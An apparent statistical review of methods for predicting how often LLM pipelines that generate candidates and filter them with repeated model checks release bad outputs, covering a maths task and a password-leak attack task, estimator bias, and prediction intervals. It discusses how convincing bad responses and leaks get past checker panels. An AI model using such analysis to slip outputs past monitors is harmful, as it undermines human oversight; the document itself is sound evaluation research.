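In the maths task with six checks and a threshold of three, a bad response has an 8.8% chance of exactly three approvals, 1.7% of four, and 0.2% of five or six, so its chance of passing, h, is 10.7%. The same sum for a good response gives g = 95.1%. Of all candidates, 0.62 × 0.107 = 6.6% are bad and pass, and 0.38 × 0.951 = 36.1% are good and pass. The predicted failure rate is therefore 6.6 out of 42.8, or 15.5%. The pipeline needs an average of 2.3 candidates per released output, at a cost of 6.45.

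In the password task, h is 8.0% and g is almost exactly 100%. The prediction is 0.0176 / 0.7975, or 2.2%, at a cost of 11.9.

### Three approvals or four

Watts and Sokol report the same two predictions, 15.5% and 2.2%, but for n = 6 and k = 4, and their 2026 text defines k as the minimum number of approvals. With a threshold of four approvals, the formulas give much lower failure rates:

| | Three approvals | Four approvals | Reported |
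|---|---|---|---|
| Maths task, failure rate | 15.5% | 3.7% | 15.5% |
| Maths task, cost | 6.45 | 8.77 | 6.42 |
| Password task, failure rate | 2.2% | 0.35% | 2.2% |

The explanation is in the 2024 version, which covers only the password task. Watts and Sokol define k there as the number of disapprovals needed to reject a candidate. With six checks and k = 4, a candidate can get up to three disapprovals and still be released, so it needs only three approvals. In general, a candidate needs t = n − k + 1 approvals from n checks. The 2026 version changed the definition of k but kept k = 4 and the corresponding prediction.

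The 2024 formulas also mistakenly use approval rates instead of disapproval rates. They subtract the probability of k or more successes from one, which is correct if each success is a disapproval. As written, they predict that 99% of leaks and almost no safe replies are released, for a failure rate of 99%. With disapproval rates, the predicted failure rate is 2.2%.

The later test of the maths pipeline also seems to have used three approvals, since it released 42% of candidates (1,000 of 2,405), and the formulas predict 43% for three approvals and 31% for four. Anyone who compares the published test results with predictions for t = 4 would therefore wrongly conclude that the estimator is several times too optimistic. The remaining calculations use t = 3 for the tested setting.

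### Finding the cheapest n and t

To choose a setting, Watts and Sokol calculate the predicted failure rate and cost for many pairs of n and t. They discard any pair if another is both cheaper and safer. A designer then picks the cheapest remaining pair that meets the required failure rate. The search takes almost no computing time because each pair only requires evaluating the two formulas.

| Checks and threshold | Maths: failure rate | Maths: cost | Password: failure rate | Password: cost |
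|---|---|---|---|---|
| n = 1, t = 1 | 31.6% | 3.2 | 5.2% | 3.1 |
| n = 3, t = 3 | 3.6% | 12.3 | 0.20% | 7.7 |
| n = 6, t = 3 | 15.5% | 6.5 | 2.2% | 11.9 |
| n = 9, t = 6 | 0.74% | 12.0 | 0.05% | 17.6 |

In the password task, three unanimous checks cost less than the tested setting and have one eleventh of its failure rate. In the maths task, three unanimous checks are a poor choice because nine checks with a threshold of six cost slightly less and fail about a fifth as often. Watts and Sokol chose the tested setting because its failure rate was high enough for a test of 1,000 outputs to find failures, and they say that both tasks have better pairs of check count and threshold. According to the average-rate estimator, this is true of the password task, but in the maths task no other pair both costs less and fails less often than the tested setting of six checks with a threshold of three.

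The case where every check must approve shows why the tasks differ. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, derive the same failure-rate and cost formulas for this rule, under which the odds of a bad release take a simple form:

F / (1 − F) = b / (1 − b) × (β/α)ⁿ

Each additional check multiplies the odds of a bad release by β/α, which is 0.28 in the maths task and 0.19 in the password task. It also lets through only a fraction α of the good candidates, so the generator has to produce more. When bad releases are already rare, cutting the odds tenfold with unanimous checks takes about 1.8 times as many candidates in the maths task but only 1.07 times as many in the password task. If a checker often rejects good work, requiring unanimity therefore means generating many more candidates, and a larger panel with a lower threshold makes better use of the checker's verdicts.

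The pipeline can release the same outputs for less money if it runs the checks one at a time and stops as soon as the outcome is certain. For three unanimous checks in the password task, this lowers the cost from 7.7 to 6.7, according to Zhao and colleagues' formula for this case.

Along the best pairs, Watts and Sokol found that the predicted failure rate falls tenfold for every 3.84 added to the cost in the maths task and every 3.52 in the password task. If that trend continued, reaching a failure rate of one in a trillion would cost about 50 times as much as an unchecked response in the maths task and 41 times as much in the password task. These figures are extrapolated from 62 bad responses in the maths task and 11 in the password task. They also assume that no bad response is more likely to be approved than the average one, which the per-response estimator does not assume.

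### How much data the estimator needs

The average-rate estimator needs little data because the failure-rate formula contains only three measured quantities, b, α and β. The cost formula adds w, which testers can calculate from token counts and prices. Since α and β are averages, the estimator can pool verdicts from all responses of the same kind and does not need a precise approval rate for any single response. The password sample contained 11 leaks in 50 raw responses, whereas a direct test of 50 released outputs would have a 33% chance of containing no failures if the true failure rate is 2.2%.

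However, a prediction from so few responses is still imprecise. The 95% Wilson interval for 11 in 50 is 12.8% to 35.2%. By the rule in *Odds Law*, the checks multiply the odds that a response is bad by h/g, which is 0.080 here. The calculation for the two ends of the interval is:

- A base rate of 12.8% has odds of 0.146, which the checks reduce to 0.0117, for a failure rate of 1.2%.
- A base rate of 35.2% has odds of 0.544, which the checks reduce to 0.0434, for a failure rate of 4.2%.

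Uncertainty in the base rate alone therefore gives the 2.2% prediction a range of about 1.2% to 4.2%. In the maths task, where the measured base rate is 62 in 100, the 15.5% prediction has a range of 10.9% to 21.5%. Stricter checks lower both ends of the range but do not narrow it in relative terms. With three unanimous checks in the password task, the prediction is 0.20% and the range is 0.10% to 0.39%. Labelling more responses narrows the range. If 110 of 500 had been bad, the 2.2% prediction would have a range of 1.8% to 2.7%.

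The approval rates are also uncertain. Watts and Sokol give β a standard error of 1.7 percentage points in the password task, which is the value for 550 independent verdicts. Even if the base rate were known exactly, this error would put the predicted failure rate between 1.3% and 3.3%. The real uncertainty is larger because the 550 verdicts come from only 11 bad responses, and verdicts on the same response are correlated.

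### Pipelines that repair errors over several steps

Many pipelines produce their output in several dependent steps, such as calculations in which each result feeds the next. If the pipeline checks every step by the procedure above, and each released step is wrong with probability F, a chain of L steps contains at least one error with probability 1 − (1 − F)ᴸ. A failure rate of 2.2% per step becomes 20% over ten steps, and the range of 1.2% to 4.2% becomes 11% to 35%.

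Pipelines that repair a rejected step, instead of drawing a new one, need a different formula for each step. Dastidar (2026), in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, gives one in an evaluation of Leni, an AI business analyst that Dastidar's own company sells. Let p be the probability that a step is correct before checking. Four rates describe the check and the repair:

- c, the catch rate, is the probability that the check flags a wrong step.
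- r, the repair rate, is the probability that the pipeline fixes a wrong step once the check has flagged it.
- f, the false-alarm rate, is the probability that the check flags a correct step.
- d, the breakage rate, is the probability that the attempted repair damages a correct step after a false alarm. (Dastidar writes b for this rate, which here means the base rate.)

A correct step stays correct unless a false alarm leads to a damaging repair, and a wrong step becomes correct if the check catches it and the repair works. The reliability of a step after checking is therefore

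p′ = p(1 − fd) + (1 − p)cr

and a task of L steps succeeds with probability (p′)ᴸ, provided that steps fail independently and any wrong step spoils the result. The failure rate of the whole task is one minus this probability. Checking helps only if (1 − p)cr is greater than pfd, meaning that the repairs fix more steps than they break.

Dastidar measured these rates on 400 spreadsheet tasks from a public benchmark. A large model edits the workbook, separate software recalculates every formula, and a small model trained for this purpose compares the results with the instructions. If the small model flags a discrepancy, the large model attempts a fix. This check ran on 397 tasks, of which 40 contained an error. The small model flagged 8 of the 40, and the large model repaired 6 of those. The small model raised no false alarms on the 357 correct workbooks. The estimates are c = 0.20, r = 0.75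 and f = 0, and d has no estimate because there were no false alarms.

Dastidar notes that the benchmark gain, 1.5 percentage points, matches the formula. This does not test the formula, because the gain and the rates come from the same six repaired tasks. The rates also describe whole tasks, so applying them to the steps of a longer task assumes that they hold there too. Even for whole tasks, the rates are uncertain. The product cr, the share of errors that the pipeline repairs, is 15% (6 of 40), with a 95% Wilson interval of 7% to 29%. A catch rate measured with one checker also may not hold for another. In a single internal run, Dastidar gave the comparison to the large model that had produced the workbooks, and the number of repaired tasks fell from six to two.

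The data do not fully support Dastidar's claim that the loop cannot do harm. The claim relies on a false-alarm rate of about zero, but finding no false alarms in 357 cases only shows, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 0.84%. If each step is 95% reliable and the pipeline repairs 15% of errors, the benefit disappears once 0.79% of correct steps suffer a damaging false alarm, which is just below that limit. If steps are already 99% reliable, the break-even point is only 0.15%, because there are fewer errors to fix and more correct steps to break.

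### How small errors grow over ten steps

Checking can affect a ten-step task much more than a single step. The figures below assume that each step is 95% reliable before checking. The second row uses Dastidar's measured rates, and the last two use invented ones.

| Check and repair | Reliability of one step | Success over ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | 59.9% |
| c = 0.20, r = 0.75, no false alarms | 95.75% | 64.8% |
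| Same, but f = 0.02 and d = 0.5 | 94.8% | 58.6% |
| c = 0.80, r = 0.75, no false alarms | 98.0% | 81.7% |

An error in the estimated reliability of a step grows in the same way. The slope of pᴸ is Lpᴸ⁻¹, so at 95% reliability each percentage point of error in p shifts the ten-step success rate by about 6.3 points. If a tester finds 380 of 400 independent steps correct, the Wilson interval for a single step is 92.4% to 96.7%, but the corresponding interval for ten steps is 45% to 72%.

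Zhao and colleagues tested such a forecast on chains of 16 arithmetic steps with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. They measured an error rate of 4.9% per step on separate problems and used it to predict that 44.8% of unchecked chains would succeed. In the test, 51 of 100 chains succeeded, which is within sampling error of the prediction. They also found that error rates varied sharply between steps, and that a single pooled rate described repeated samples poorly.

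Variation in difficulty can bias the forecast in either direction. Suppose steps are 99% reliable in half of the tasks and 91% reliable in the other half. The average is still 95%, but ten-step success is 64.7% instead of the forecast 59.9%, because the easy tasks succeed about 90% of the time. If every task has five steps of each kind, success is 59.3%, slightly below the forecast. A tester who measures only isolated steps cannot tell these cases apart, so it is worth running some complete tasks as well.

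Longer tasks require a more accurate estimate of the error rate. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) planned a run of the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 1,048,575 moves, using model calls that vote on each move until one answer leads by a set margin. They first measured each model's error rate on a sample of moves, then used it to project the cost of a full run with each model and to set a margin of three votes. The full run made no errors. Under their formula, a margin of three gives a 99% chance of a perfect run if individual votes are wrong 0.2% of the time, but only 34% if they are wrong 1% of the time. The formula also assumes that votes are independent, but the first two votes on a move were both wrong more often than independence would predict. Discarding overlong and badly formatted replies reduced the number of these double errors.

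Repairing the same output several times calls for a different calculation, since the rounds do not each add a new step that can fail. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, predict accuracy over many rounds from how often one round keeps correct answers and fixes wrong ones. In Dastidar's terms, these probabilities are 1 − fd and cr, and accuracy approaches a ceiling of

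cr / (cr + fd)

whatever the accuracy at the start. With cr = 0.15 and fd = 0.01, the ceiling is 93.75%, so an output that starts out 95% reliable gets slightly worse with every round. Yang and colleagues compared their predictions with five rounds of self-correction for eight models on eight datasets and found a close match. In those experiments the models simply answered the question again, with no external check. A pipeline with a fixed checker may level off sooner than predicted, because an error that the checker missed in the first round may be one that it will always miss.

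## Predicting the failure rate from each response's own approval rate

The average-rate estimator assumes that checkers are equally likely to approve any bad response. In practice, some errors are obvious and others are convincing, and most of the bad responses that get through have convincing errors. Suppose checkers always reject half of the bad responses and approve the other half 40% of the time. The average approval rate is 20%, so the estimator predicts that requiring approval from three checkers will release 0.2 cubed, or 0.8%, of bad responses. The true share is half of 0.4 cubed, or 3.2%.

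The prediction goes wrong after the first check. That check approves 20% of bad responses, all from the convincing half, so the second and third checks each approve 40% of what reaches them, and 3.2% of bad responses pass all three (0.2 × 0.4 × 0.4). Han calls this a survivorship effect. The error grows with each added check that must also approve, so the prediction is 4 times too low for three checks and 32 times too low for six. More data does not help, because even a perfectly measured average approval rate gives the wrong answer.

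For thresholds below unanimity, the direction of the error depends on the threshold and the approval rates. The chance that at least t of n checks approve a response is an S-shaped function of its approval rate, curving upwards below (t − 1)/(n − 1) and downwards above it. Variation in approval rates around a given average raises the average chance of release where the function curves upwards and lowers it where the function curves downwards. If release requires three approvals out of six, the curvature changes at an approval rate of 40%. Most bad responses fall below 40% and most good ones above it, so variation within each group raises the failure rate by letting more bad responses and fewer good ones through.

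The average-rate estimator overestimates safety in settings like Watts and Sokol's but not in very lenient ones, so their description of it as systematically overestimating safety doesn't always hold. If one approval out of six were enough, the estimator would predict that 74% of the bad responses in the example get through, when the true figure is 48%.

### The formula and its cost

The per-response estimator, Estimator 2 of Watts and Sokol, avoids the averaging. A tester samples M responses, labels each as good or bad, and runs R checks on each. Let aⱼ be the share of checks that approved response j, and let yⱼ be 1 if the response is bad and 0 if it is good. The chance that response j would pass n checks with threshold t is

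qⱼ = Σ (n choose i) aⱼⁱ (1 − aⱼ)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

where the sum runs from i = t to i = n. The predicted failure rate and cost are then

F = Σ yⱼqⱼ / Σ qⱼ

Cost = (1 + nw) / ((1/M) Σ qⱼ)

where these sums run over all M responses and w is again the cost of one check relative to one response. The formulas treat the sample as a miniature of the generator, which produces each of the M responses equally often. They need no separate base rate because the sample already contains bad responses in roughly the right proportion.

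In one example, eight of ten responses are good and two are bad. Checkers approve each good response 95% of the time, the first bad response never, and the second 40% of the time. With three unanimous checks, the good responses contribute 8 × 0.857 = 6.86 to the sum of the qⱼ and the bad ones contribute 0.064, so the failure rate is 0.92%. The average-rate estimator gives 0.23%. If a check costs as much as a response, the two cost predictions are almost identical, at 5.8 times the cost of an unchecked response, because nearly all the responses the pipeline releases are good.

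With six checks, the setting tested, the per-response estimator predicts a failure rate of 17.2% in the maths task and 4.2% in the password task, while the average-rate estimator predicts 15.5% and 2.2%. As the S-shaped curve would suggest, the published cost and failure rate for the maths task imply that the checks release about 12% of wrong answers instead of 11%, and 93% of correct ones instead of 95%. If almost all safe replies pass in the password task, the 4.2% prediction means that the checks release about 15.5% of leaks, nearly twice the 8.0% that the average implies.

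### Too few responses

Watts and Sokol prefer the per-response estimator when collecting enough data for it is reasonable. The number of verdicts is a poor measure of how much data they had, because the 550 verdicts on leaks in the password task cover only 11 leaks.

The published standard error of 1.7 percentage points for the leaks' average approval rate is calculated as if the checkers' verdicts were independent. If checkers never approved half of all leaks and approved the rest 36.8% of the time, the average would still be 18.4%, but the standard error would be 5.7 points. The choice of leaks contributes 5.5 points and the randomness of the checks contributes 1.5 (their squares add), so even unlimited checks on the same 11 leaks would only reduce the standard error to 5.5 points.

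*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) shows the same problem in a simulation of 20 tasks with 20 attempts at each. Pooling all 400 attempts gives a standard error of 2.5 percentage points for the average success rate, but the correct figure for a new set of tasks is 7.3. The pooled figure is also wrong for the original 20 tasks alone, where the standard error is about 2.0 points. A pipeline keeps generating new responses, so a prediction of its failure rate has to include the uncertainty about responses outside the sample.

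Small samples are most misleading when the dangerous responses are rare. Suppose 2% of all candidates are bad responses that checkers approve 90% of the time. A pipeline that requires three approvals out of three checks would release 73% of them, which could easily make them the main source of failures. A sample of 50 responses has a 36% chance of containing none, in which case the per-response estimator would omit them.

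### Too few checks per response

Running only a few checks on each response makes the measured approval rates noisy, and the formula counts this noise as real variation. Suppose a response has a true approval rate of 40% and the tester runs five checks. The measured rate might be 20% or 60%. The cubes of these rates are 0.8% and 21.6%, which average 11.2%, while the cube of the true rate is 6.4%. Over all possible results of the five checks, weighted by their probability, the average is 12.4%.

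When a response must pass every check, this bias makes bad responses look more likely to pass than they are, which is the opposite of the average-rate estimator's error. If each approval rate is estimated from 50 checks, the estimated chance that a response with a true approval rate of 40% passes three out of three checks is 9% too high on average. For six out of six, it is 50% too high.

This bias explains only a small part of the higher prediction for the password task. If all 11 leaks had a true approval rate of 18.4%, noise in the measured rates would raise their estimated average chance of release from 8.0% to about 9.2%, well short of 15.5%. The true approval rate must therefore be much higher for some leaks than for others.

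Resampling the data does not remove the bias. In *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, Ye (2026) simulated repeated tests on fixed sets of problems and found that bootstrap intervals built from measured rates had too little coverage in 41 of 135 settings.

### Averaging over subsets of the recorded checks

A tester can avoid the bias by using the recorded verdicts directly. Any n of the R checks on a response are a real example of what n checks would do. The tester can therefore estimate the chance of release as the share of all possible groups of n checks that contain at least t approvals. If X of the R checks approved the response, this share is

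Σ (X choose i)(R − X choose n − i) / (R choose n)

summed from i = t to i = n. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Your LLMs Capable of Stable Reasoning?*, use this formula to measure how consistently models solve problems. Han gives the version for unanimous checks on bad responses.

If three of five checks approved a response, only one of the ten possible groups of three checks is all approvals, so the estimate is 10%. Cubing the measured approval rate of 60% would give 21.6%. If only two of the five checks approved it, no group of three is all approvals, so the estimate is zero. Individual estimates can therefore be far off, but for a fixed response they average to the correct value over repeated tests. Cubing the measured rate is biased because, as Milletarì and Kundu explain, it in effect draws verdicts with replacement, and reusing a verdict is not the same as running a new check.

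The predicted failure rate can still have a small bias because it divides one estimated sum by another. This bias shrinks as the number of responses grows.

The table compares ways to use about 550 checks on bad responses in the opening example, where a bad response's true chance of passing all three checks is 3.2%.

| Bad responses | Checks on each | Standard error, subset averaging | Average estimate from measured rates |
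|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 50 | 1.2 points | 3.5% |
| 55 | 10 | 0.9 points | 4.7% |
| 110 | 5 | 1.0 points | 6.2% |
| 183 | 3 | 1.3 points | 8.3% |

Subset averaging is most precise with about ten checks per response, although any number from 5 to 11 is nearly as precise. Using fewer responses with more checks each may be preferable because it reduces labelling. At the password task's base rate of 22%, finding 55 bad responses requires labelling about 250 responses, while finding 11 requires labelling 50.

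The tester could also run more checks on the responses where they matter most. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) estimates how often a model will solve a problem at least once in many attempts, and gives more attempts to the hardest problems. Its formula for the best allocation also applies to approvals. For three unanimous checks, the formula gives a bad response with a 40% approval rate about 26 times as many checks as one with a 10% rate. In the paper's simulations, a similar rule that adapts as results come in helped most when a few problems were much harder than the rest, but the benefit was hard to isolate on real data. Subset averages can become biased if earlier verdicts determine how many checks a response gets, so the final estimate should use fresh verdicts.

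### Settings with more checks than the tester recorded

Subset averaging works only if n is at most R, and no other unbiased estimator can avoid this limit. The chance of passing n checks is a polynomial of degree n in the approval rate. By a theorem of Kolmogorov, which *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) applies to repeated attempts by language models, R independent yes-or-no results allow unbiased estimates only of polynomials of degree R or less in the underlying probability.

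Sampling more responses does not generally solve the problem either. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove that R results per item determine only the averages of the first R powers of the underlying rates. For example, a tester might run one check on each of a million bad responses and find that 20% of the checks approve. Every response could have a 20% approval rate, or checkers could always approve a fifth of the responses and never approve the rest. Requiring three unanimous approvals would release 0.8% of bad responses in the first case and 20% in the second. One check per response efficiently measures the average approval rate but gives no information about how the rate varies between responses.

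The ambiguity shrinks as R grows, but it can still be serious. Singh and Singh used data on Llama-3-8B's attempts at maths problems to calculate what share of problems would remain unsolved after 1,000 attempts. Even with an unlimited supply of similar problems, 16 attempts per problem would only place that share between 0.09% and 17%, while 64 attempts would place it between 6.6% and 6.8%. The same mathematics applies to a bad response that has to pass all of 1,000 checks.

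A fitted model of how approval rates vary can give predictions for n above R, but it requires an assumption about the shape of that variation. Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, used ten attempts per task to predict how often 60 attempts would all succeed. Across 104 combinations of model and benchmark, the average error was 12.0 points with measured rates and 4.9 with a fitted mixture of Beta distributions. When there were at least as many recorded attempts as the prediction covered, subset averaging was more accurate than the mixture on every dataset, so it is the better choice when n is at most R.

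Singh and Singh also give an interval that doesn't need such a model. When release requires n unanimous approvals and n is at least R, the upper limit for the share of bad responses released is the Clopper–Pearson upper limit for the share that all R checks approve. None of the 11 leaks in the password sample received all 50 approvals, so the two-sided 95% upper limit is 28% for 50 or more unanimous checks. A tighter limit would require further assumptions.

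### Exponential scaling

Watts and Sokol fit a straight line to the logarithm of the predicted failure rate against cost, then extend it to a failure rate of one in a trillion. The line falls much less steeply when the predictions come from the per-response estimator.

| | Average-rate estimator | Per-response estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Maths: added cost per tenfold reduction | 3.84 | 9.91 |
| Maths: total cost at one in a trillion | 50 | 109 |
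| Password: added cost per tenfold reduction | 3.52 | 13.4 |
| Password: total cost at one in a trillion | 41 | 160 |

All costs are multiples of the cost of an unchecked response. Accounting for differences between responses roughly doubles the projected cost in the maths task and quadruples it in the password task.

The straight lines have a theoretical basis. Let u be the highest approval rate of any bad output and v the highest of any good output, and suppose v is greater than u. A designer raises n and t together so that the required share of approvals, s = t/n, stays between u and v. As n grows, the share of checks that approve an output settles near its true approval rate. The most-approved good output therefore passes almost every time, while even the most-approved bad output passes with a probability that shrinks roughly as e^(−nD), where

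D = s ln(s/u) + (1 − s) ln((1 − s)/(1 − u))

The compute required grows only in proportion to n, because the number of candidates per released output stays bounded. The failure rate therefore falls exponentially as compute increases.

The formula also largely explains why the estimators disagree. If the required share of approvals is 70%, each tenfold reduction in a bad output's chance of release takes about 4 more checks when u is 20% and about 12.5 when u is 40%. The average-rate estimator uses the average approval rate of bad responses as u. In the per-response estimator, the most-approved bad response in the sample eventually determines how fast the estimated failure rate falls as checks are added.

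The printed theorem contains a slip. It defines P as the probability that the released output is the most-approved one, and states that ln(1/P) grows at least in proportion to cost. But P approaches 1 as the checks get stricter, so ln(1/P) approaches zero. The proof concerns ln(1/(1 − P)), which does grow, and the exponential argument holds with this correction.

The condition is that the output with the highest approval rate is safe. This can hold even if the generator rarely produces that output, but the pipeline then needs much more compute. If only one candidate in 1,000 is a good output that checkers approve more often than every bad one, a rule strict enough to exclude the bad ones needs about 1,000 candidates per released output. The failure rate still falls exponentially as compute increases, but the pipeline may need too much compute to be practical.

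If the condition fails, adding checks can make the pipeline worse. Suppose 20% of candidates are bad, every check approves the same 1% of the bad ones, and each check approves good candidates 95% of the time. If every check must approve, adding checks rejects more of the good candidates but never that 1%, so the failure rate is about 3% with 50 checks and 30% with 100. If only 70% of the checks must approve, the failure rate levels off at 0.25%.

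### Testing the trillion-to-one extrapolation

Watts and Sokol report that the condition held in both of their tests, meaning that some good response in each sample had a higher approval rate than every bad one. They acknowledge that nobody can guarantee it for all possible responses, because there are too many.

Neither the sample of 50 responses in the password task nor the sample of 100 in the maths task contained a bad response that every check approved. By the rule of three, such responses could still make up about 6% of all candidates in the password task and 3% in the maths task. At those frequencies, the failure rate in either task could not fall below about 7%, however many checks the pipeline ran.

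Much rarer exceptions would also make the extrapolation wrong. If one candidate in a million in the password task were a leak that checkers always approved, the failure rate would level off at about 1.3 in a million, over a million times the projected one in a trillion. A sample of 50 responses would have a 0.005% chance of containing such a leak. To show with 95% confidence that always-approved leaks are rarer than one in a trillion, a tester would have to label about three trillion responses and find none.

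## Comparing predicted with observed failure rates

Watts and Sokol tested both estimators by running each pipeline, with six checks per candidate, until it released 1,000 outputs. In the maths task, 156 of the released answers were wrong. In the password task, 32 of the released replies were unsafe because they gave away information about the password.

| | Maths task | Password task |
|---|---|---|
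| Candidates generated | 2,405 | 1,137 |
| Bad outputs among 1,000 released | 156 | 32 |
| Observed failure rate | 15.6% | 3.2% |
| 95% Wilson interval | 13.5% to 18.0% | 2.3% to 4.5% |
| Average-rate prediction | 15.5% | 2.2% |
| Per-response prediction | 17.2% | 4.2% |

The published interval for the maths task, 13.4% to 17.8%, is a Wald interval, but with this many failures another method would give nearly the same result. Both maths predictions lie inside either interval. In the password task, the per-response prediction lies inside the interval and the average-rate prediction falls just below it. The Clopper–Pearson interval starts at about 2.2%, so whether the average-rate prediction is excluded depends on the method.

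### What the totals can show

The password result is weak evidence for the per-response estimator. 32 failures in 1,000 are only about twice as likely if the true rate is the 4.2% it predicted as if it is the 2.2% the other estimator predicted. The maths result favours the other estimator, since 156 failures are about 2.5 times as likely at a true rate of 15.5% as at 17.2%. Together, the two tests hardly favour either estimator.

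The predictions are also uncertain because both use the same small calibration samples. If the password sample had contained 15 leaks instead of 11, with the same approval rates, the average-rate estimator would have predicted 3.3% and the per-response estimator 6.2%. The average-rate estimator would then have nearly matched the observed rate with the same assumptions.

### The parts of the password result

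According to the published counts for the password test, the checks rejected 137 candidates, of which 136 were leaks and one was a safe reply. Another 32 leaks passed, so 168 of the 1,137 candidates were leaks.

| | Average-rate prediction | Per-response prediction | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 22% | 22% | 14.8% |
| Share of leaks released | 8.0% | about 15.5% | 19.0% |
| Share of safe replies released | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 99.9% |
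| Share of all candidates released | 79.8% | 81.4% | 88.0% |
| Failure rate | 2.2% | 4.2% | 3.2% |

The generator leaked the password less often than in the calibration sample, and the checks let through a larger share of the leaks than either estimator had predicted. The first error raised the predicted failure rates, and the second lowered them. The estimated odds that the generator would leak the password were 1.63 times the observed odds. The average-rate estimator put the chance of releasing a leak, relative to a safe reply, at 0.42 times its observed value, so its predicted odds of failure were 0.68 times the observed odds (1.63 × 0.42). For the per-response estimator, the corresponding figures were 0.81 and 1.32. Because the two errors partly offset each other, both predictions were closer to the observed failure rate than their less accurate component was to its own observed value.

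With the test's own base rate of 14.8%, the average-rate estimator would have predicted a failure rate of 1.4% and the per-response estimator 2.6%, both below the observed 3.2%. The original per-response prediction was too high only because it used too high a base rate, so this test does not show that the estimator tends to overestimate the failure rate.

The share of leaks released separates the estimators much better than the total does. The 95% Wilson interval for the observed 32 in 168 (19%) is 13.8% to 25.7%, which includes the per-response estimator's prediction of 15.5% and excludes the average-rate estimator's 8.0%. Taking both predictions as exact, the observed result is more than 10,000 times as likely under the per-response prediction. The average-rate estimator could match the observed share only if checkers approved leaks 26% of the time on average, instead of the measured 18.4%.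 If all leaks have the same approval rate, the measured rate would have to be off by more than four standard errors. An error that large would be much less surprising if approval rates differ widely between leaks, but then the estimator's central assumption is false. The checkers may also have been more lenient in the test than during calibration.

It is less clear whether the two base rates differ. They were 11 in 50 and 168 in 1,137, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 16% of the time. In their 2024 version, Watts and Sokol also mention that the attack had worked 20 times in 100 during earlier testing. If those trials were separate from the 50, the combined rate is 31 in 150, and chance would produce a gap at least as large as the resulting one only about 6% of the time. The gap may exist because they used this prompt after it had worked often, and a prompt picked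 for a high rate tends to do less well when tried again.

The paper does not break down the 1,405 rejected answers for the maths task, so we can only estimate a range for the share of wrong answers released. If the checks released 90% to 100% of correct answers, they released 10.0% to 10.6% of wrong ones. The average-rate estimator implies 10.7% and the per-response estimator about 12%, so the simpler average-rate estimator was slightly closer here. Sampling error is about ±1.5 percentage points, so this is only weak evidence in its favour.

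The cost of a released response depends only on the release rate, because each candidate costs the same amount to generate and check. The maths pipeline released 41.6% of its candidates, compared with predictions of 42.8% and 42.4%. Each released response cost 6.61 times as much as an unchecked one, compared with predictions of 6.42 and 6.48. The published interval for this cost, 6.45 to 6.77, seems to extend only one standard error each way. A 95% interval would be about 6.3 to 6.9, which includes both predictions. In the password task, the cost was about 10.8, below the predictions of 11.9 and 11.6, because the release rate was higher than predicted, almost entirely due to there being fewer leaks to reject.

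### Prediction intervals

A confidence interval around the observed failure rate accounts only for the randomness of the test. To judge whether a prediction agrees with a result, a tester needs a prediction interval, which is a range for the future result that also allows for errors in the prediction. *Constructing Prediction Intervals Using the Likelihood Ratio Statistic* (Tian, Nordman and Meeker, 2021) defines the interval's coverage as the probability that it contains the future result, taken over repetitions of both the original data collection and the future observation.

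For a checked pipeline that releases nearly all good candidates, an approximate interval is easiest to calculate on the logarithm of the odds, ln(F/(1 − F)). The variance of the difference between prediction and result is roughly

1/(Mb(1 − b)) + (s/h)² + 1/(NF(1 − F))

where s is the standard error of h, the estimated chance of releasing a bad candidate. The first two terms come from the calibration sample and the third from the test. For the average-rate prediction in the password task, they are 0.117, 0.052 and 0.046. The total is 0.215, its square root is 0.464, and 1.96 times that is 0.909. Since e^0.909 is 2.48, the interval runs from the predicted odds divided by 2.48 to the predicted odds times 2.48, which is a failure rate of 0.9% to 5.3%.

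For the per-response estimator, s must reflect how much leaks differ in their chance of release. If that chance has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points across leaks (an illustrative figure), then s is 4.5 points for 11 leaks and the interval is 1.7% to 10%. Both estimators' intervals contain the observed failure rate of 3.2%, and each contains the other estimator's prediction.

A larger test barely narrows the average-rate interval, but a larger calibration sample does:

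| Calibration responses (M) | Released outputs tested (N) | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | 0.9% to 5.3% |
| 50 | 10,000 | 1.0% to 4.8% |
| 500 | 1,000 | 1.4% to 3.6% |

In the maths task, the same calculation gives a range of about 10% to 23% for the average-rate prediction. The close match between the predicted rate of 15.5% and the observed rate of 15.6% was therefore partly luck. Even if the estimator's assumptions held exactly, its prediction would be this close only about one time in 40.

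Intervals should be wider when outputs share prompts. *Prediction intervals for overdispersed Poisson data* (2024) addresses a similar problem in counts of rare events. It adds the calibration and future variances and multiplies both by a factor for clustering. A tester can also simulate the interval by resampling whole prompts with their responses and verdicts, recalculating the prediction each time, and drawing a random number of failures at the predicted rate. However, resampling 11 leaks cannot produce a kind of leak missing from the sample.

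### Designing a better comparison

A comparison of estimators is more informative if the tester plans it around the problems above:

1. Before generating any test outputs, write down the settings, the predictions and their prediction intervals.
2. Draw new prompts from the same source as the calibration prompts, and generate new candidates with the same model versions and instructions.
3. Record every verdict, and label the rejected candidates or a random sample of them.
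4. Compare predictions with results at several thresholds, using calibration samples of several sizes.

Recording the predictions before the test prevents the tester from adjusting a definition or a threshold after seeing the result. The record should include the exact release rule, because there was confusion over whether the tested pipelines required three or four approvals.

Testing on new prompts matters because a prediction can fit the calibration prompts well and still be wrong on others. Iyengar calibrated on half of the tasks in each benchmark and tested on the other half. On a set of programming problems, the true success rates of the two halves differed by up to 3 to 8 percentage points, and this difference accounted for most of the prediction error. Watts and Sokol generated new candidates but reused the calibration prompts, so their tests could not detect this kind of error.

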